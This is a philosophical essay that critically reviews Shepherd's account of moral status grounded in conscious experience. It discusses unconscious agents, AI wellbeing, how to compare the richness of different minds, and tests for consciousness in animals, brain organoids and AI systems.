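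Shepherd, who has defended a consciousness-based view, says these arguments have reduced his confidence in it. He adds that people who still hold such a view might accept policies that don't depend on it. Policymakers could then look for evidence of capacities other than sentience when they write rules for protecting animals. They could do the same for research on lab-grown brain tissue, since researchers have already connected neurons to a computer and reported that the neurons learned to play a version of Pong.

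The journal published several commentaries alongside Shepherd's paper. *Do You Mind?* (2023) calls his case for considering a broader range of psychological features "defensible". *Defending Sentientism*, by Walter Veit and Heather Browning, rejects all his arguments. They say that critics of sentientism have to explain why unconscious evaluation would matter, given that even simple machines can evaluate things. They also distinguish what makes a life go well from which beings matter morally. Friendship and knowledge might be good for conscious beings, beyond any pleasure they bring, without being good for beings that aren't conscious.

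Veit and Browning are right that Shepherd gives little positive reason to think there is value in an unconscious mind. His argument from ignorance only removes a reason to think there is none. That may be enough for policy, where the question is whether to take the risk. But a regulator would need to know which capacities to look for, and Shepherd largely leaves that for later work.

### Agents with goals of their own

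Mogensen proposes autonomy as a basis for moral status. He imagines Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot and never feels anything. She reflects on what to do, makes reasonably accurate judgements about what is worthwhile, and acts on them, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. Mogensen infers that nothing can be good or bad for her, because what is good for someone must engage their feelings. But he thinks we could still wrong her. If your vegan housemate needs more protein, you shouldn't slip meat into her lentil stew, even if she would benefit and never notice. This is wrong because it overrides her authority over her own life. Similarly, he says, killing a person seems about equally wrong whether they are happy or depressed.

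But the housemate presumably has feelings about eating meat. Her case shows that some of our duties to people don't aim at their welfare, but it doesn't show that we would have the same duties to someone who had never felt anything. To show that, Mogensen relies on the intuition that it would be wrong to kill any number of beings like Artemis to give a hamster a juicy huckleberry. If he is right, the problem for Shepherd lies mainly in premise 3, because Artemis would have moral status in virtue of her authority over her own life, even if her life contained nothing of value.

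Mogensen is inclined to doubt that an unconscious being could be autonomous. An autonomous agent needs justified beliefs, and your conscious experience of seeing snow is part of what justifies your belief that it has snowed. People with blindsight, who can guess correctly about objects they have no experience of seeing, don't seem to have the same justification. So Mogensen supports the claim that Vulcans matter but leaves open whether zombies do.

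Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, start from welfare instead. They discuss language agents, programs that use a language model to plan and act, drawing on written records of what they have observed and what they want. In a simulated town that researchers built in 2023, one agent had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans. On many theories of desire, this agent wanted the party to happen. If well-being consists in getting what you want, a successful party was good for the agent, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this is true whether or not the agent is conscious. They don't claim to have proved that such agents have well-being.

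Their conclusion is about well-being. To get from there to moral status, they assume from the outset that anything with well-being has a moral status that obliges us to consider what is good for it. Veit and Browning would reject this assumption, since they think only conscious beings matter. Mogensen would reject the conclusion about well-being. He thinks satisfying a desire makes a life better only if the desire involves feeling, so the party planner would have no well-being. But a similar being with much better judgement might still be autonomous.

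In his book, Shepherd briefly replies to views that base moral status on agency. If practical reasoning were enough for moral status, he says, then a machine whose only job was to take in his problems and tell him what to do would have a status similar to his. He was answering Nicholas Agar, who had argued that beings with better practical reasoning would have higher moral status than we do. The example works well against Agar. But the machine has no plans of its own, so turning it off would not thwart any. Kagan's robots and Artemis do have plans of their own, so the example doesn't show that they lack moral status.

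The party planner is harder to classify. Its designers wrote its goal into its initial description, which may make the goal seem less its own, though humans don't choose their first goals either. Mogensen's account suggests that it matters whether the agent could reflect on the goal and give it up.

To exclude agents with goals of their own from moral status, Shepherd would have to rely on DeGrazia's claim that nothing is at stake for a being that doesn't care. He still finds that claim attractive but no longer thinks it settles the question. At the end of the 2024 paper, he says that valence sentientism, broad sentientism and non-necessitarianism are all reasonable views and that none compels "unwavering support". Philosophers' intuitions about these cases conflict, and they shift when someone introduces a new thought experiment. He thinks this should make us less confident in any view that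 rests on them.

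## Comparing and detecting conscious minds

Even if Shepherd is right that feeling is enough for value, we would still have to work out how much value is available to a dog, a lobster or a machine, and whether any of them feels anything. Shepherd offers premise 4 as help with comparing minds, but his book contains almost nothing that would help us detect them.

### Size and coherence

In chapter 13, Shepherd starts by comparing experiences within a single life. He asks readers to imagine that they are about to upload a copy of their mind into a virtual world and must rank the kinds of experience it will have. He expects them to rank these by their overall shape, and to put near the top those that involve what they care about most. A person's evaluative space consists of their cares and all the other ways they tend to evaluate things in experience. Even within one life, some rankings are hard,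 such as comparing watching your children open Christmas presents with the feeling after one beer.

Comparisons between species are harder, because we can't rely on both beings caring about the same things. In chapter 14, Shepherd therefore describes evaluative spaces more abstractly, by their size and internal coherence. Size depends on the number, type and subtlety of a being's capacities for evaluating things with feeling. One being might have four subtle capacities, involving touch, sight, hearing and emotion. Another might have cruder versions of those four, plus equally crude senses of smell, temperature, electric fields and bodily damage. The second being's space is larger in number of capacities but smaller in subtlety, so size involves more than one measure.

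Internal coherence depends on how well memory, reasoning and knowledge connect a being's experiences. A rabbit taught to fear a shape seen only with its left eye shows no fear when its right eye sees it. Horses are much better at transferring what they learn from one eye to the other. Daniel Dennett concluded that there is nothing it is like to be a rabbit, but Shepherd uses the case only to show that minds can be more or less unified.

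Shepherd claims that, in general, a larger and more coherent space gives a being the potential for both more valuable and worse experiences. A composer can get more from a Debussy étude than a small child can, because the composer has a more refined ear. But a child playing tag probably has a better time than the composer playing squash. Shepherd suggests this is because the child is more absorbed or because her body isn't worn out. Both explanations are plausible, but neither involves the size or coherence of the space, so those two measures leave out something that affects how good an experience is.

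### How to combine the measures

In an invented example (not Shepherd's), mind A scores 8 for size and 3 for coherence, and mind B scores 4 and 7. If size has a weight of 0.7 and coherence 0.3, A's total is 6.5 and B's is 4.9. If we reverse the weights, A gets 4.5 and B gets 6.1. A scores higher overall only when size has more than half the weight.

Shepherd's account doesn't determine the weights. The example also oversimplifies the problem. It assumes that someone has already combined number and subtlety into one score for size, and that the scores can be added, whereas Shepherd expects size and coherence to interact. Weights would be unnecessary if one mind scored higher on every measure, but many animals have senses that humans lack, so even a human may not score higher than a dog on all of them.

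Shepherd acknowledges that the value of experience may be as hard to compare across minds as the amounts of beauty in a Paul Klee painting and a Czesław Miłosz poem. If so, he says, "direct comparisons between entities with very different minds will rarely be appropriate", and we should instead describe the value along each dimension. Yet in chapter 16 he says that when we must choose whom to kill, we should compare evaluative sophistication, which he calls a function of size and coherence.

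The two chapters don't strictly contradict each other. "Rarely" allows exceptions, the warning applies only if value has several dimensions, and Shepherd adds that slight differences need not decide who lives. But having to choose makes a comparison more urgent, but no easier. If we could save only one of minds A and B, Shepherd would tell us to consider which is more sophisticated, and we couldn't work that out from his account.

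In chapter 17, Shepherd considers the view that all but the simplest and dullest conscious minds have "incalculable worth". We would then not need to rank most animals below humans, though he admits we would have to radically change how we treat them. This view still gives no guidance to someone who must choose between a dog and a man.

### Intense pain in simple minds

The size and coherence of an evaluative space seem better suited to describing experiences of music than experiences of agony. In a note to chapter 14, Shepherd mentions a third way to describe such a space, by its peaks and valleys, meaning how powerful its experiences can be. He thinks size and coherence might capture much of this, but allows that a being with a fairly simple space could have very high peaks and very deep valleys.

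At the start of the book, Shepherd asks how bad it is for a lobster when a restaurant boils it alive. That presumably depends mostly on how much it hurts, and having few capacities doesn't obviously make pain milder. Someone with a burn can understand that it will heal, while a simpler animal may have nothing in its mind but the pain. But a person can also dread what the burn will do to them.

How a mind's complexity relates to the intensity of its experiences is an open question. *Mind and Value*, an undated research agenda from the Global Priorities Institute, includes the question of whether honey bees, if they have pleasant and unpleasant experiences, have only a fraction of our range of intensity. If simple minds can feel pain as intensely as ours can, premise 4 will be least reliable in cases of severe physical pain, which are among the cases where we most need guidance.

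### Later attempts at comparison

In his 2021 chapter, Shepherd divides "phenomenal richness" into three measures. Size is the number of properties, and types of property, that a being can experience across all its experiences. Complexity is the number it can bring together in one experience. Coherence is how well its experiences make sense in relation to each other, which gives its life some structure over time. He compares a being's capacity for feeling to a painter's skill, and the rest of its psychology to the paints and brushes available.

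Adding complexity as a third measure usefully separates the unity of one experience from the unity of a life, but it also requires setting a third weight. Intensity is mentioned as one way capacities for feeling vary, but none of the three measures covers it.

Shepherd hopes that researchers can find the psychological and neural mechanisms behind each measure, and so estimate richness from brains and behaviour. He draws on work in neuroscience that replaces a single scale of consciousness with a space of many dimensions. Some animals may occupy regions of this space that humans never reach, so he thinks it isn't obvious that humans have higher moral status than many other animals. He can't yet say what a level of richness would be, and he blames ignorance, "my own in particular and ours in general". The research he wants could improve the scores for minds A and B, but it couldn't supply the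 weights, because how much coherence matters compared with size is a question about value.

Animal welfare researchers have come closer to actual estimates. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, proposed finding measurable proxies for the characteristics that matter, weighting them by importance, and scoring animals on each. Its Moral Weight Project, which ran from May 2021 to February 2023, developed a method for estimating differences in animals' capacity for welfare, as Fischer reports in *New Open Access Book*. *A theoretical approach to improving interspecies welfare comparisons* (2022) proposes a similar method that uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs.

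These methods have the advantage of letting other people see the weights, change them, and check whether the ranking changes. But this doesn't show which weights are right. If we drew the weight for size at random between 0 and 1, mind A would rank above mind B about half the time, and that result would reflect our ignorance rather than anything about the minds. The Moral Weight Project also relied on a hedonistic theory of welfare, which Shepherd rejects, so he couldn't simply use its numbers.

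Tatjana Višak questions whether richer minds have a greater capacity for welfare. According to a review of her book *Capacity for Welfare Across Species* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she accepts that species differ in their cognitive and emotional capacities but doubts that these differences matter to welfare. She thinks it at least as plausible that the capacity for welfare is equal across species, though she concedes that her arguments are not decisive. If she is right, and the value in a mental life varies with welfare, premise 4 is false whatever the weights.

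*The Moral Importance of Low-Welfare Species* (2025) takes the more common view that many fish, birds and small mammals probably have much smaller welfare ranges than ours. But it measures welfare over a whole lifetime, and one reason it gives is that these animals live shorter lives, which doesn't make an hour of their pain any less bad.

### Whether an undetectable criterion is useless

All these comparisons assume that the beings compared have conscious experiences. In chapter 16 Shepherd assumes that some machines will one day be at least potentially conscious, and asks what their moral status would be. In chapter 17 he says that his account is "of no help" in finding out what animals experience, and he recommends close attention to the sciences of animal minds. He isn't entirely pessimistic, and cites Andrew Barron and Colin Klein, who argue that insects are likely to be conscious because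 their brains have structures that work like the midbrain structures that support consciousness in vertebrates.

Some writers argue that we should look for a criterion we can observe instead of consciousness, because we have to decide now how to treat crabs and robots and can't tell which of them are conscious. John Danaher proposes asking whether a being behaves roughly like beings we already think have moral status. For animal welfare, Marian Dawkins proposes looking at health and whether animals get what they want.

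Dung (2022), in *Why the Epistemic Objection Against Using Sentience as Criterion of Moral Status is Flawed*, replies that what gives a being moral status is different from the signs we use to recognise that status. Similarly, being H2O makes something water, while being clear and tasteless is only a sign that it is water. Dung presents a dilemma for the case where consciousness gives minds their moral status, but someone proposes an observable feature, F, as a better criterion.

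1. If F reliably accompanies consciousness, we can detect consciousness by looking for F.
2. If it doesn't, F doesn't reliably accompany moral status either, so we shouldn't use it.

The difficulty of detecting consciousness doesn't give us a reason to replace consciousness as the basis for moral status in either case. Dung says the rational response is "to despair" if we really can't detect it.

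This is a good reply for someone who thinks only consciousness gives a mind moral status. It helps Shepherd less now that he takes agency seriously as an alternative, since a test for planning could be worth using even if it revealed nothing about consciousness. Dung accepts that other criteria may be adequate if consciousness does not ground moral status.

A correct criterion may still be hard to apply. Dung suggests weighing a being's interests by the probability that it is conscious, so that a 50 per cent probability would halve the weight of its suffering. On Shepherd's account, we would also need to know how much value to discount, which the account doesn't specify for very different minds.

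### Precaution and brain complexity

Shepherd's 2021 chapter borrows a precautionary principle from Jonathan Birch. An order of animals, such as the decapods (which include crabs and lobsters), meets the principle's standard of evidence if there is statistically significant evidence of at least one credible sign of sentience in at least one of its species. Birch holds that policymakers should then act without waiting to weigh the costs and benefits.

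Klein objects that research on decapods might help to cure cancer, so protecting them could harm humans. In response, Shepherd rewrites Birch's standard to cover levels of richness. A group would meet the standard for level X if it showed enough credible signs of richness at that level. He doesn't specify X or the number of signs, and calls the proposal "rough and painfully speculative". The proposal also brings back the problem of comparison, since someone would have to weigh the decapods against human patients.

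He adds that precaution should depend on feeling, not just on consciousness. Peter Godfrey-Smith has suggested that spiders may have sophisticated perception but little feeling, and that the opposite may be true of gastropods such as slugs and snails. If so, on Shepherd's view we might protect snails before spiders, though someone who rejects premise 2 would have less reason to.

Shepherd cites the Perturbational Complexity Index as evidence that tests of this kind are possible. A researcher sends a magnetic pulse into a person's brain, records the electrical response from the scalp, and calculates how complex that response is. The index indicates how closely the parts of the cortex and thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, work together. It distinguishes wakefulness from non-REM sleep and does better than chance at telling apart unresponsive, minimally conscious and locked-in patients.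 It might therefore help doctors treat someone like the injured skier in Shepherd's book.

Shepherd acknowledges that the index can't yet make fine comparisons between different kinds of system. Its developers designed it for the human cortex and thalamus, so the same score from a very different brain might mean something different, and a computer program has no brain to stimulate. Shepherd hopes that if complexity goes with richness in humans, we may be able to infer something similar about other animals.

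The index describes a person's present state, but an evaluative space is a set of capacities, so the index does not measure evaluative space even in humans. A composer in dreamless sleep would score low but would still have the capacity to appreciate Debussy. The index also does not show whether someone feels anything good or bad. A Vulcan, who is conscious but has no such feelings, would presumably score as high as we do if its brain were like ours.

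Shepherd's proposal in chapter 18 of the book fits his account better. Researchers have tried to communicate with brain-injured patients by scanning their brains, but in one study only three of 68 patients gave accurate yes-or-no answers. Shepherd suggests also studying patients' responses to emotional stimuli and comparing them with those of healthy adults. This would at least be a way to look for feeling, though only in humans.

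### How to validate a test

In the 2024 review *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth, Shepherd and colleagues ask how anyone could show that a test for consciousness works. In one test, a researcher asks an unresponsive patient to imagine playing tennis and looks for the brain activity that healthy people show. A patient who passes is very probably conscious, but one who fails may simply not have heard or understood. For AI systems the problem is roughly reversed, because an unconscious system might still follow commands.

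To know how often a test for consciousness is wrong, we would already need to know which beings are conscious. We could rely on a theory, but Bayne and colleagues count at least 22 that researchers take seriously, and we would need tests to decide between them. They prefer to start with people who can report their experiences, see which tests agree, and then move gradually to less similar populations, revising their confidence in each test as they go. They compare this to how thermometers developed. People first checked them against their own sense of hot and cold, and later used them to correct it.

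The comparison assumes that consciousness, like heat, has a single underlying nature. Bayne and colleagues acknowledge that if consciousness arises in fundamentally different ways in different systems, tests that start from humans may detect only minds like ours. Birch raises a further doubt, at least for type-B materialists, by arguing that no fact settles which physical property counts as consciousness.

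In *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals* (2024), Brown, Paul and Birch accept the strategy but want to include many animals from the start. They object that the review treats the Perturbational Complexity Index as potentially applicable to AI but not to birds. Many tests already exist for animals, and researchers can repeat them across species and ages to see which results correlate. Some measure how animals combine feelings with other information when they make decisions, which is closer to what Shepherd needs. Brown and colleagues also ask whether the index tracks experience itself or only functional states such as wakefulness.

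### Animals, organoids and AI systems

The evidence of consciousness is strongest for animals. In *Ethics and Regulation of Human Brain Organoid Research*, Ishida, Kagan and colleagues (2026) describe laboratory mice as certainly sentient and bees as plausible candidates. Researchers still disagree about what makes a mouse conscious. In *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026) plan to test two leading theories in mice and non-human primates. According to workspace theory, consciousness occurs when information becomes available across the brain. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with a system's internal structure of causes and effects.

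These theories have different implications for brain organoids, small structures that scientists grow from human stem cells to model parts of the brain. Ishida and colleagues think current organoids are very unlikely to be sentient, because none develops beyond the equivalent of parts of an early prenatal brain. But they say methods for detecting sentience in organoids are not well established. Researchers have joined organoids to model the pathways that carry pain signals, but responding to a harmful stimulus is not the same as feeling pain.

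They advise, much as Shepherd does, that researchers should need a stronger justification for using an organoid the closer it comes to sentience. They oppose a general ban, partly because scientists might then use animals that would suffer more.

Consciousness is even harder to detect in AI systems. As *Methodological issues in consciousness research* explains, we can pick a theory of consciousness and check whether a system has the feature the theory requires, but another theory may give the opposite answer. Unless we have a reason to prefer one theory, our conclusion is arbitrary. Behaviour is also a poor guide, because language models can talk fluently about feelings whether or not they have any.

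This uncertainty has led to opposite policy proposals. Dung would give the benefit of the doubt to AI systems with general, flexible and robust intelligence. In *A Human-Centric Framework for Debating the Ethics of AI Consciousness Under Uncertainty*, Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2025) would presume that AI systems are not conscious and put the burden of proof on anyone who says they are. They worry, for example, that operators might hesitate to shut down a malfunctioning system in an emergency. The disagreement is largely about whether it would be worse to treat a non-conscious system as conscious or a conscious system as non-conscious.

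Shepherd's account gives a reason not to use intelligence to judge how rich a mind's experiences are, even if intelligence turns out to be a good sign of consciousness. He thinks a conscious machine could be highly intelligent but have a very small evaluative space, making it morally similar to a very simple animal. He also imagines a machine that designs buildings and evaluates materials and sites with great sophistication, and thinks its experiences might contain a great deal of value. The two machines could be equally intelligent, and no validated test could show which had the richer experiences.
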